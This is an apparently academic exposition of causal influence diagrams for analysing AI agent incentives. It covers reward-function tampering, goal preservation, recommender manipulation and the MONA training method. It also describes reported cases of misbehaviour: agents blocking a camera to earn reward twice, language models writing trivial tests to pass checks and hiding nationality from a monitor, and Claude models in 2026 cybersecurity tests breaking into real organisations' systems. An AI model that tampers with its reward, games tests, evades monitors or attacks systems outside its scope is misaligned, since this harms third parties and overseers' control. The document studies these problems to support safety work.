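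Recent work on decision problems chooses variables for other purposes. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) splits the state into variables and draws their relations as a causal influence diagram to plan when the environment may change. Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026), in *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*, merge states to make large problems solvable. In their running example, an electric taxi must deliver a passenger without running out of battery. This takes 93 states on a 3 × 3 grid and about ten million on a 100 × 100 grid. Their method starts with a property of interest, such as an empty battery. It finds minimal sets of conditions on the variables that suffice to produce a given prospect of that outcome, then merges the states that satisfy the same sets. On several standard benchmarks, the resulting small models yielded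 nearly optimal policies for the original problem. The method takes a lot of computation because it currently has to analyse the full problem first, though causes found in a small version often carried over to larger ones.

Their results depend on naming the property in advance, and a merger can allow near-optimal reward while losing information that a safety analyst needs. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, if the analyst chose "the agent stands on a parameter tile" as the property, the method would keep states apart when they differ in how likely the agent is to end up on such a tile. If the property were "the diamond reaches the goal area", the method could merge those states.

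## One time step or many

Some effects of an action reach a reward only at a later time step. If the modeller draws a single step, the diagram has no node for that reward, and the path test can rule out an incentive that the system has.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an agent that makes paperclips and has an input terminal through which people can correct its reward function. At each step, the agent is rewarded according to the function currently on the terminal. It can either make 10 paperclips, for a reward of 10, or spend the step tampering with the terminal by entering a new function that gives a reward of $10^{10000}$ whatever happens. The new function takes effect one step later. Over one step, making paperclips earns 10 and tampering earns 0. Over two steps, making paperclips earns at most 20, while tampering earns $10^{10000}$.

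A one-step diagram of this agent has a path from the action through the paperclips to the reward. The reward function also has an arrow to the reward, but the action cannot change the function in time, so the graph admits no instrumental control incentive on it. An unrolled diagram, which has a separate copy of each variable for every time step, adds the missing path:

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2.$$

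Unrolling also removes the loop created by merging the original and influenced opinions in the recommender example. With one copy of each variable per step, opinions affect the next posts, which affect the next opinions, and no path returns to where it began.

### How many steps to draw

Adding time steps to a diagram can change the result from "no incentive" to "possible incentive", but never the reverse. The longer diagram includes every node and arrow of the shorter one, so it also contains every path.

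The modeller has to draw only a limited number of time steps if every step has the same $n$ variables and the same arrows, and no arrow reaches beyond the next step. If a path from the decision to some copy of $X$ visits the same kind of variable twice, the modeller can cut the stretch between the two visits and move the rest earlier. The shortest such path therefore has at most $n-1$ arrows, and so does the shortest path from there to a reward. If no path appears within $2n$ steps, adding more steps will not produce one. In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, which has a state, reward parameters, an action and a reward at each step, eight steps are enough, and the tampering path appears within two.

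Whether a system would act on such a path depends on the numbers. Holtman's cats-and-pandas recommender, from the comments on *Counterfactual control incentives*, is a convenient test. Its users click on a cat post with probability 0.5, on a first panda post with probability 0.4 and on later ones with certainty, and leave as soon as they don't click. In Holtman's version, a single decision fixes all five posts. Suppose instead that the system picks each post separately and counts the expected clicks on the next $h$ posts. Cats earn $1 - 0.5^h$ and pandas earn $0.4h$:

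| Posts counted | All cats | All pandas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 2.00 |

No mixed sequence beats the better of the two. A system that counts only the next click shows cats every time, and its diagram has no path from the user's fondness for pandas to that click. Counting a second click adds the path and, with these numbers, also changes the system's choice. However, the incentive to influence fondness depends on which decision the system is making. When it picks the last of the five posts, there is no later click for fondness to affect, so even a system that counts all five clicks has no such incentive at that point.

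The number of steps to draw depends on how many rewards the system's planning or training takes into account, not on how long the system runs. Holtman's paper includes an agent that acts indefinitely but plans only $N$ steps ahead each time. It never starts a plan whose reward comes only after more than $N$ steps. The recommender shows cats forever if $N = 1$, but $N = 2$ is enough for it to recommend pandas.

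The modeller also partly decides what counts as one step. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, draw a recommender in which the response to a post depends on the opinions the user held before seeing it. The post can change only the opinions behind the next response, so the path for manipulation requires a second recommendation. The recommender diagram in *Agent Incentives* contains such a path with only one decision, because its single step covers at least two moments, one when the posts influence the user's opinions and a later one when those opinions affect the clicks.

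Shortening the horizon removes only the influence that increases later reward. Suppose users clicked on a first panda post with probability 0.6. A system that counts one click would then show pandas, and users would become fond of them as a side effect. The system has no instrumental control incentive on fondness, because there is still no path from its decision through fondness to its reward. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses a broader definition, under which an objective creates an incentive for reward influence if every optimal policy makes a person's preferences develop differently from how they would under a policy of inaction. By that definition, the one-click system does have an incentive to influence its users.

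### Several decisions or one policy

In an unrolled diagram, an incentive at one decision can depend on what the agent does at the others. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) illustrates this with a combination lock that opens on 9, 9. The agent enters the two digits in sequence and earns 1 if the lock opens. It has an instrumental control incentive on the second digit if the first is 9, but not if the first is 8, because the lock then stays shut whatever the second digit is.

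Carey therefore distinguishes four versions of a multi-decision incentive, depending on whether it must hold under all optimal policies, at least one optimal policy, all policies, or at least one policy. In the lock example, the incentive on the second digit holds under all optimal policies but not under all policies. This difference matters during training, when the agent may not yet have learned the first digit.

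To apply the path test, the modeller picks one decision and treats the others as chance nodes. Carey proves that a missing path then rules out all four versions. If there is a path, the graph admits the weakest version, in which the incentive holds under at least one policy, but the test does not establish the others. The weakest version can hold even when another optimal policy has no such incentive. For example, let $X$ copy the first action, let the second action observe $X$, and let the reward equal the second action, with each action 0 or 1. One optimal policy chooses 1 and then copies $X$, so changing $X$ would reduce the reward to 0. Another chooses 1 the second time regardless of $X$, so changing $X$ would not affect the reward.

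The path in this example runs through an information link, which cannot happen with a single decision. With two decisions, an agent can gain by changing what it or another agent will observe later, so a model that omits an information link can hide an incentive.

When a diagram has several decisions, a complete graphical test for value of information exists if it has sufficient recall. This roughly means that later decisions retain enough information from earlier ones for the agent to optimise its decisions one at a time, starting with the last. The condition may fail if an agent forgets or if members of a team can't share what they know. For diagrams without sufficient recall, Carey proves that information can be valuable in many cases that the strongest existing test does not settle, but presents the result as only a step toward a complete test.

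A modeller can avoid several decisions by treating the choice of policy as the only decision. Holtman's diagrams come close to this, with the same policy function written above every decision node. To define the optimal policy, Holtman turns all these nodes into chance nodes that follow a candidate function, then selects the function with the highest expected utility. If we give the function its own node $\Pi$, with an arrow to every action, the diagram has only one decision, so the single-decision path test applies.

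The graph admits an incentive on $X$ for $\Pi$ exactly when a path leads from at least one of the actions through $X$ to a reward. The policy node therefore combines the results for the separate actions. It misses no incentives, but it no longer shows which actions have them. For the recommender, the test gives a "maybe" for fondness but does not show that the choice of the last post has no such incentive. For the lock, the policy node describes an agent that chooses both digits together, so the analysis omits the fact that the second digit is irrelevant while the first is wrong.

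Questions about information also change meaning. Suppose a fitness system makes one recommendation after observing a step count. The single-decision test, applied to the policy $\Pi$, checks whether knowing the count before choosing the policy could help. The result is "maybe", because the count carries information about fitness. But knowing the count earlier could not help, since the policy already specifies a response to every possible count. The test misses this because it allows the recommendation to depend on the policy and the count in any way.

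Using a policy node also assumes that one objective governs all the actions. That assumption fails for an agent whose reward function may change while the agent is running.

### Current-reward-function optimisation

Schmidhuber's remedy for reward tampering was to score predicted future states with the current reward function. Everitt and colleagues show that when an agent makes several decisions, this remedy can be implemented as two different designs, which behave in opposite ways.

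At time $k$, the agent chooses its action to maximise the sum of $R(S_t;\Theta_k)$ over later times $t$. If the user changes the reward function, the agent chooses its next action to maximise the new one, so its plans can conflict over time. For example, it might push rocks into the goal area and later push them out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency, and the two designs differ in whether the agent takes it into account.

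An agent that does so predicts that its later actions will serve whatever reward function is then in place. To draw this, Everitt and colleagues use a game graph, an influence diagram with more than one agent. The first action belongs to agent 1, whose rewards all use $\Theta_1$, and the second belongs to agent 2, whose rewards use $\Theta_2$. An information link connects $\Theta_2$ to the second action, so the graph contains the path

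$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R(S_3;\Theta_1).$$

Agent 1 can influence what agent 2 does by influencing the reward function. A successor is most useful to agent 1 if it has the same goal, so agent 1 has an incentive to keep the reward function as it is. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents would generally protect their goals for this reason.

The other design ignores time-inconsistency. The agent plans as though it would choose all later actions itself, still using $\Theta_1$ and without observing any later reward function, so its diagram has only one agent. The path through the task still runs from $A_1$ through $S_2$ to an imagined second action, an imagined state $S_3$ and the reward $R(S_3;\Theta_1)$. The link from $\Theta_2$ to the second action is gone, so no path leads from $\Theta_2$ to any reward in the agent's objective. Everitt and colleagues conclude that this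 agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function, assuming certain other arrows are also missing.

In the gridworld, the implemented reward function starts out paying +1 for each of the two rocks and −1 for the diamond, and visiting the user corrects it. The following scores use the initial function, per time step once everything is in place:

| First moves | What the agent actually does next | Score if it considers the change | Score if it ignores the change |
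|---|---|---|---|
| Walk through the user's tile | Delivers the diamond | −1 | 2 |
| Go round the user | Delivers the rocks | 2 | 2 |
| Go round the user and flip the diamond parameter | Delivers everything | 1 | 2 |

The agent that considers the change walks around the user, leaves the parameters unchanged and delivers rocks. The agent that ignores the change expects to deliver rocks in all three cases, so it chooses only by the length of the walk. The shortest route crosses the user's tile, because the user stands directly below the starting tile and a wall blocks the way to the right. The agent takes this route, receives the correction and then delivers the diamond as intended.

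This good outcome depends partly on the layout, because the agent is indifferent to correction and does not seek it. If the user stood away from the direct route, the agent would have no reason to make a detour and would deliver rocks, like the agent that protects its reward function.

The two diagrams describe different agent designs. Both agents score states with the current reward function, but they make different predictions about who will act later. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between them depends on whether it is more important to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. They also cite work suggesting that the training algorithm may determine which design results. Some variants of SARSA, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next, may naturally account for changes to the reward function, while Q-learning, which learns from the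 next action that currently looks best, may naturally ignore them. A modeller therefore has to find out how the system learns before deciding who owns the second action.

Holtman draws two diagrams for each agent to separate the actual future from the imagined one. The "learning world" shows what happens to the agent, including real changes to the input terminal. The "planning world" shows the future the agent optimises. In a safer version of the paperclip agent, the initial reward function scores every step of the planning world, and later signals from the terminal no longer affect the agent's actions there. The agent now gains nothing by entering the new function, so it makes paperclips. The path is missing only from the planning world, so in the learning world the agent's actions can still affect the terminal.

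Carey gives an example in which two diagrams of the same system show different incentives. A Q-learner estimates the reward that each action will eventually bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. If we draw it as an agent that maximises reward, a path runs from the action through the next state to the reward. We could equally treat only the part that compares the estimates as the agent, with the estimate as its utility. The estimate depends on the current state and the action, so there is no path through the next state and no instrumental control incentive on it. Carey warns that the system's influence on the next state may still be "finely-tuned" to its objective, even though that influence counts as a side effect in the second diagram. This problem can arise in any one-step diagram whose immediate utility is itself a forecast of later reward.

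### Experiments on horizon

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a learning algorithm would find the two-step path in their diagram. Their simulated recommender shows a user 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns reward for clicks. There are five types of user. A "strong left" user, for example, initially clicks on left-wing posts with probability 0.4 and on the others with probability 0.1. Posts from the opposing side gradually make users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75.

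They trained a Q-learning agent on this population and ran 10,000 evaluation episodes for each type of user. The agent exploited the polarising effect on every type of user except the centrist. With left-wing users, it mostly spent the first quarter of the episode finding out what they liked, then showed mainly right-wing posts despite their low click rate, and then benefited from the users' increased interest in left-wing posts.

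Rough arithmetic shows why the horizon matters. Suppose it takes $k$ right-wing posts to bring a strong left user to the maximum, and ignore any gains along the way. Over $h$ posts, this strategy gets $0.1k + 0.75(h-k)$ clicks, compared with $0.4h$ for showing left-wing posts throughout. It gets more clicks only if $h$ is greater than about $1.86k$. If $k$ were 10, the system would have to count clicks over at least 19 posts, although the path appears in the diagram with only two. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulation, so the result is evidence that a standard algorithm will exploit such an effect, not that real users respond this way.

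Training the system to maximise only its immediate reward can fail to avoid the problem, as an early experiment by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. An agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Constant defection earns −0.5 per step. Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1, so constant cooperation earns 0 per step. An agent that counts only the present reward should still always defect, and ordinary learners with that objective defected almost every time.

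Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many learners train in parallel and copies of the best-performing 20% replace the worst 20% at regular intervals. Each learner still optimised only its immediate reward, yet large populations often learned to cooperate. A learner that has just cooperated receives a higher reward at the next step, so it is more likely to be copied. The one-step diagram is correct for the individual learner, but it leaves out the process that selects among learners. That process in effect chooses a policy, and a diagram with a policy node has a path from the policy through the action at one step to the reward at the next.

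When a different outer process optimised total reward over an interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step, as the path test would suggest. Population-based training produced cooperation even with one-step intervals. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this selection responds to a correlation, since a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous step and is now receiving the benefit. They also found cooperation without an outer process. In three of five runs, a Q-learner set to ignore future rewards kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time, apparently because its present action was correlated with its previous one. The path test assumes that the agent knows which effects its action causes, but these learners treated correlation as causation.

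The proposed remedy was to rotate the learners through different copies of the environment, so that each cooperative act benefited a learner other than the one that made it. This brought cooperation close to its original level, with exceptions of up to 20% in small populations with short intervals. Rotation did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had produced faster and larger changes in users' interests. The extra change appeared only among learners with accuracy above 60%, so a weak system could pass a test that a stronger one would fail.

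A more recent method is meant to keep an agent useful in the long term without long-term optimisation. In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train an agent to maximise only the reward for its present action, but include in that reward an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. In their diagram of ordinary reinforcement learning, paths lead from an action through all later states to later rewards. In the diagram for MONA, the only utilities are the immediate reward and the approval, so no path to a utility runs through later states. The agent can still have an incentive to manipulate the overseer's approval of the present action, because the path from the action to that approval remains.

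Farquhar and colleagues tested the effect of horizon, the number of steps that the agent optimises over, in a gridworld where the agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with a box, then push in both and collect the reward twice. They varied the horizon from 1 step to 50, the full episode, and simulated the overseer's approval using the value of following the intended strategy. With a horizon of one step, the agent did not learn to block the camera. With longer horizons, it did so more often. When they made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task reliably, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without blocking.

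They also trained language models on tasks with two steps. In one, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and was then rewarded for writing code that passed them. Ordinary reinforcement learning led it to write the same trivial test ten times and then code that returned a constant. With MONA, the model earned less of this reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. In another task, a model summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan from its summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, which predicted the correct answer perfectly in this artificial dataset. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the one trained with MONA did not.

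The result depends on where the approval comes from. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on the outcome of a loan decision that a frozen copy of the model made from the summary, the agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary. Freezing the later decision-maker turns a decision node into a chance node, but leaves intact the path from the summary through the loan decision to the approval. A human overseer who only predicts the outcome could cause the same problem if the predictions are too accurate. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the future reward obtainable under an optimal policy, MONA produces a policy that is optimal over the full horizon. They offer this as evidence that the method need not limit performance. But if blocking the camera leads to more measured reward, this kind of approval will favour it too, and the agent will behave as if it had a long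 horizon even though its diagram doesn't include one.

Behaviour does not always improve or worsen steadily as the horizon grows. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. They also note that a short-sighted agent can unintentionally carry out the first stage of a harmful plan if that stage gives a high immediate reward.

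MONA's guarantee also depends on the size of a step, which the designer chooses. In the programming task, the model wrote its tests and its code in separate steps, so the reward for passing the tests did not influence how it wrote the tests. If it had produced both in a single output with a single reward, that output would have had a path through the tests to the reward, and short-sighted optimisation would not have removed it. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

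## Arrows that were left out

The safety claims about MONA, the redesigned recommender and the remedies for reward tampering all depend on certain arrows being absent from their diagrams. If the real system contains an influence that one of those arrows would represent, the claim may be wrong. Adding an arrow affects instrumental control and value of information differently.

### How many arrows away a "no" is

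With one decision, an extra arrow can create an admitted instrumental control incentive but never remove one, because every existing path stays in place.

Adding an arrow never removes an instrumental control incentive that a graph admits, but it can remove the incentive from a particular model. Let $X$ copy a decision of 0 or 1, and let utility equal $X$. The agent chooses 1, and it has an instrumental control incentive on $X$ because utility would fall to 0 if $X$ were 0. Now let the decision also affect utility directly, so that utility is 1 if either the decision or $X$ is 1. The agent can still choose 1, but $X$ then makes no difference to utility, so this model lacks the incentive even though its graph admits it.

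Suppose a graph has no path from the decision $D$ through $X$ to a utility node $U$, and $X$ does not precede $D$. Adding two arrows, $D \to X$ and $X \to U$, creates such a path. One new arrow is enough if the graph already has a path from $D$ to $X$ or from $X$ to a utility node. If it has neither, one arrow can't be enough, because the path would have to use that arrow twice, which would require a loop in the graph.

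If the agent observes $X$, or something that $X$ influences, a path already runs from $X$ to $D$. A path from $D$ back to $X$ would then form a loop, which the graph does not allow, so no added arrow can create an incentive on $X$. The same holds in practice for an unobserved variable that took its value before the decision, because the decision cannot affect it, even though the graph would allow an arrow from $D$ to it.

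*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) describes a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online and wants the students to do well in a test. The diagram admits an incentive on attendance but none on student illness, which affects attendance but has no arrow from the decision. Adding that arrow would make the diagram admit an incentive on illness, and the arrow is plausible because students can infect each other in a lecture hall. The lecturer already knows the reviews of a recent paper when deciding, so no added arrow could create an incentive on them. If we added campus café sales to the diagram as an isolated node, an incentive on them would need two arrows, one from the decision to sales and one from sales towards the test results. The decision probably affects sales, but it is hard to see how sales would affect the test.

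For a small diagram, an analyst can check every missing arrow. Fox, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *PyCID*, present a Python library that takes a list of arrows and finds the nodes that admit each type of incentive. One of their examples is the redesigned recommender, which earns reward for predicted clicks. It has five nodes and six arrows, and only four more arrows would fit without creating a loop or giving the utility node a child:

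- original opinions → posts
- original opinions → predicted clicks
- model of original opinions → influenced opinions
- influenced opinions → predicted clicks

Adding the last of these four arrows would create an incentive on influenced opinions, but adding all of the other three would not. The conclusion that the redesign removes the incentive therefore depends on the assumption that the last arrow is absent. A route through a variable outside the diagram would count as the same arrow, for example if the company retrained its click predictor on users' latest behaviour before scoring the posts.

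Adding one or two arrows can reverse any finding of no incentive for a variable that does not precede the decision, so the number of arrows needed is a poor measure of a system's safety. Their plausibility matters more. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al.) notes that causal relationships often follow from how designers build the agent and its objective. This is most convincing for arrows into the utility node, since the designer writes the objective. An arrow from the decision to $X$ depends on what the agent's actions can affect, and a more capable agent can affect more.

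A designer could try to remove the arrow from the agent's actions to its reward function by isolating or encrypting the reward process. In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues do not expect this to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may get around most defences. They instead propose changing the objective so that the agent does not benefit from influencing its reward function.

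### Information links can remove value

Value of information can disappear when the modeller adds an arrow. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt and colleagues describe a Mr Jones, who reads a weather forecast and decides whether to water the lawn. The forecast $O$ is a noisy reading of the weather $S$, and the state of the grass, $U$, depends on the weather and the watering:

$$S \to O \to D \to U, \qquad S \to U.$$

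Suppose that half of all days are rainy and that the forecast is right 80% of the time. Utility is 1 if Mr Jones waters on a dry day or doesn't water on a rainy one, and 0 otherwise. Expected utility is 0.5 without the forecast and 0.8 with it, so observing the forecast is worth 0.3. The forecast also has value of control. If Mr Jones could choose how it depends on the weather, he would make it perfectly accurate and gain another 0.2.

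Suppose he can also see the weather itself by looking out of the window, which adds the link $S \to D$. His expected utility is 1 with or without the forecast, so the forecast has no value. It would have no value with any other numbers either, because it carries information about the grass only through the weather and so adds no information once he knows the weather. The link from the forecast to the decision is therefore nonrequisite, and the minimal reduction removes it. No directed path then leads from the forecast to utility, so the forecast has no value of control either.

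Only an information link can have this effect. An arrow between other variables does not change what the agent observes, so it leaves every existing route for information open. Such an arrow can create value of information but cannot remove it, unless it puts the variable downstream of the decision, where the concept does not apply. For example, the arrival of Mr Jones's newspaper has no value of information in the original diagram. If rain delayed deliveries, a late paper would be evidence of rain, which could be useful alongside an imperfect forecast. An information link can also create value, as when the key to a code becomes useful only because the agent can see the coded message.

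The possibility of losing value matters for safety because some designs rely on a person's input being useful to the agent. *Agent Incentives* says there is a *response incentive* on a variable if, under every optimal policy, some change to the variable would change the decision. Everitt and colleagues note that a designer may want a response incentive on a shutdown button. A graph admits a response incentive on a variable if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from that variable to the decision. When Mr Jones looks out of the window, the graph no longer admits a response incentive on the forecast.

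A user's instructions can lose their influence in the same way. A direct learning agent tries to maximise the intended reward function, which it cannot observe, and treats what the user tells it as evidence. In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, this agent visits the user as soon as possible if it knows the user's information is trustworthy. If it could observe the user's preferences directly, it would have nothing to learn from the visit. Everitt and colleagues warn that a direct learner can also ignore an update because it wrongly judges it uninformative, which may happen if its designer has misdescribed how the user's data relates to the user's preferences.

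### Three assumptions about the reward function

The previous section described two agents that score future states with their current reward function. According to the paper on reward tampering, the only reason the agent that considers later changes to the function can have to influence it is to preserve it, and the agent that ignores those changes has no reason to influence it. These claims require up to three assumptions, each of which rules out an arrow. Here $\Theta_t$ is the implemented reward function at time $t$ and $\Theta_*$ is the intended one.

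| Assumption about the reward function | Example of an arrow it rules out | Needed if the agent considers changes? | Needed if the agent ignores changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private: it does not affect the state | $\Theta_2 \to S_3$ | Yes | Yes |
| Uninformative: it gives no information about how the state will change | $\Theta_* \to S_3$ | Yes | No |
| State-based: it scores states, not later reward functions | $\Theta_2 \to R(S_2;\Theta_1)$ | Yes | Yes |

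If the reward function is not **private**, both agents gain the path

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to S_3 \to R(S_3;\Theta_1).$$

Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that changes its reward function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate. Suppose a trading partner can read the agent's reward function and cooperates only if the function rewards cooperation. Using invented numbers, suppose also that the agent's current reward function values mutual cooperation at 3, cheating a cooperative partner at 5 and mutual cheating at 1. If the agent leaves the function alone, the partner cheats and the agent gets at most 1. An agent that accounts for how the change will affect its later behaviour expects to cooperate and get 3. An agent that ignores this effect expects to win the partner's trust, then cheat and get 5. Both agents therefore change the function, but the second is wrong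 to expect that it will cheat afterwards.

If the reward function is not **uninformative**, the new route carries information and is not a directed path from the agent's action:

$$\Theta_2 \leftarrow \Theta_* \to S_3.$$

The user's preferences affect both how the user updates the reward function and what happens next in the world, so an agent that will observe $\Theta_2$ before its second action can use it to predict $S_3$. The graph already allowed an incentive on $\Theta_2$, because the agent could use it to influence its own later action. The new arrow undermines the claim that the agent's only motive for influencing the reward function is to preserve it. In Everitt and colleagues' example, the agent modifies its reward function because the user's reaction might reveal something useful. If an agent ignores changes to its reward function, it plans as though it will never see the later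 version, so the new arrow gives it no reason to modify the function in this way.

If the reward function is not **state-based**, the first reward function can assign value to what the second one is, which creates the path

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R(S_2;\Theta_1).$$

The paper gives no example of this failure, but a designer could easily cause it. In the gridworld, the agent that ignores changes is indifferent to correction. Suppose the designer tries to fix this by adding a bonus of 1 to the initial reward function for every step at which the parameters differ from their starting values. The agent now has a reason to visit the user and be corrected, but it could earn the same bonus by stepping on the diamond parameter's tile and changing the parameter itself. It will choose whichever fits better with delivering rocks.

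A modeller who also represents the agent's uncertainty about how the environment works must assume more missing arrows. The environment's parameters and the implemented reward function must not affect each other or have a common ancestor. Everitt and colleagues say that the three main assumptions would be easy to miss without careful causal modelling and may not fully hold in many contexts. They recommend judging case by case how badly each assumption fails and what the consequences are.

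### How strong the arrow has to be

The graph cannot help with the first part of that judgement, because it treats a faint influence and a strong one alike. Suppose the company that runs the recommender doesn't want to give up real clicks entirely, and sets

$$U = (1-\lambda) \times \text{predicted clicks} + \lambda \times \text{actual clicks}.$$

In the original click table, the neutral post has 0.5 predicted clicks and 0.5 actual clicks, while the polarising post has 0.4 and 0.7. The polarising post therefore scores $0.4(1-\lambda) + 0.7\lambda = 0.4 + 0.3\lambda$, which is greater than the neutral post's 0.5 only if $\lambda > 1/3$.

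| Weight on actual clicks, $\lambda$ | Neutral post | Polarising post | Best post | Change in score if opinion were as under the other post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Neutral | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.43 | Neutral | +0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.49 | Neutral | +0.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.52 | Polarising | −0.12 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | Polarising | −0.30 |

For any $\lambda$ above 0, the graph has an arrow from influenced opinions to utility, so it admits an instrumental control incentive on opinion. The last column shows that this model also has the incentive for every positive $\lambda$ in the table. But the system behaves as it did without the arrow until the weight on actual clicks passes one third. A designer who rejected every system that admits the incentive would reject the one with $\lambda = 0.1$, which never shows the polarising post.

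The threshold is the neutral post's lead in predicted clicks divided by the clicks that the polarising post gains by changing opinions, which gives $0.1/0.3 = 1/3$. If moderate users clicked on the polarising post at a rate of 0.49, the threshold would be $0.01/0.21$, or about 5%. So a weak arrow can still change what the system does if the harmless option is only slightly better without it. Formal sensitivity analysis applies the same kind of test to causal assumptions in general.

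### A test environment with an open connection

In 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of its cybersecurity tests contained an arrow it had assumed was absent. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an AI model has to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. The prompts told Anthropic's Claude models that they had no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and that neither the company nor the partner that ran the test environment knew. Some of the models broke into the systems of real organisations.

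Anthropic doesn't describe the case with causal diagrams, but it is easy to translate into one. The intended diagram has no arrow from the model's actions to outside systems, which alone would rule out an instrumental control incentive on those systems, however capable or determined the model was. But the connection was open, so the arrow existed. The rest of the path, from outside systems to the flag, existed only in the models' picture of the situation, because the flag was part of a fictional scenario. The prompts didn't correct that picture because they didn't say which systems were in scope.

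The two mistakes were related. In four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. According to Anthropic's alignment assessment of September 2026, the model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was in scope because it had the same name and was reachable from the exercise network. The model thus treated the open connection as evidence for the second arrow. A safety argument that treats two missing arrows as independent safeguards and multiplies their small probabilities of error could therefore be far too optimistic.

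The open connection made the break-ins possible, but it doesn't fully explain the models' behaviour. In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found six that had led to break-ins. It later found a seventh in transcripts that its first search had missed. The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, while an internal research model stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real. But when Anthropic reran that model from points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack, so the decision to stop may have been luck.

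The July report called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way, discounting evidence that they were on the real internet, and had pursued the task recklessly. In reruns of the Opus 4.7 incident, clues that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to proceed. Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour when Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

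Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The July report says that checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Such a check directly tests whether an arrow was rightly left out, but it can find only the routes that the checkers think of. The same report contrasts the incidents with one that OpenAI had disclosed nine days earlier, in which models escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software vulnerability. An accurate diagram of that environment would always have included an arrow for that route, but the environment's designers had no way to know this until a model used it.

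## Systems that share a graph but differ in their incentives

A causal influence diagram can omit an important influence even if all its arrows are correct. The arrows show which variables depend on which, but not where the rule for each dependence came from. This omission doesn't matter if the rule is a fixed fact about the world. But training produces many of the rules in an AI system, and those rules would have been different if the world that supplied the training data had been different. Two systems can therefore share a graph but behave differently, for a reason that the path test cannot detect.

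### Values and mechanisms

A variable's mechanism is the rule that determines how the variable depends on its parents. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses mechanised causal graphs, in which every variable $X$ has a separate mechanism node $\tilde X$ with an arrow to $X$. Arrows between mechanism nodes show which mechanisms respond to which.

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy and a quarter of the time it slips the other way. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and the left square with probability 0.1. The mouse therefore finds the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$ if it chooses right, and with probability 0.3 if it chooses left.

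Suppose an experimenter moves the cheese to the left square in a single run, after the mouse has learned to go right. This changes the value of a variable. The mouse still goes right, so it gets the cheese only if it slips. If the experimenter instead makes the left square the likely one in every run, the mechanism changes, and the mouse can learn to go left. An arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's decision rule represents this adaptation. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) describes the first kind of change as an intervention made after the agents choose their policies, and the second as one made before.

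Hammond and colleagues allow arrows between mechanisms only into decision rules, so the mechanisms of chance and utility nodes are fixed. Under this restriction and some further assumptions, Kenton and colleagues prove that one can convert an ordinary diagram into a mechanised graph and back without losing anything. However, if a chance or utility node's mechanism depends on another mechanism, an ordinary diagram cannot represent that dependence.

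### Two readings of the redesigned recommender

The redesigned recommender earns reward for predicted clicks, and Everitt and colleagues warned that the predictor must not include the effect of posts on opinions. Kenton and colleagues use the mechanised graph to show what goes wrong if it does. Let $H_2$ be the user's influenced opinions, $U$ the predicted clicks and $D$ the choice of posts. If the company trains its predictor on past click data, as is common, then people who reacted differently to posts would have produced different data, a different predictor and a different policy:

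$$\tilde H_2 \to \tilde U \to \tilde D.$$

The ordinary graph has no arrow from $H_2$ to $U$ however the company trained the predictor. The click table shows how much the training matters. The neutral post scores 0.5 throughout, so the recommendation depends on the score of the polarising post:

| Effect of polarising posts on moderate users | Score from a predictor of unchanged users | Score from a predictor trained on click data |
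|---|---|---|
| They become extreme | 0.4: show the neutral post | 0.7: show the polarising post |
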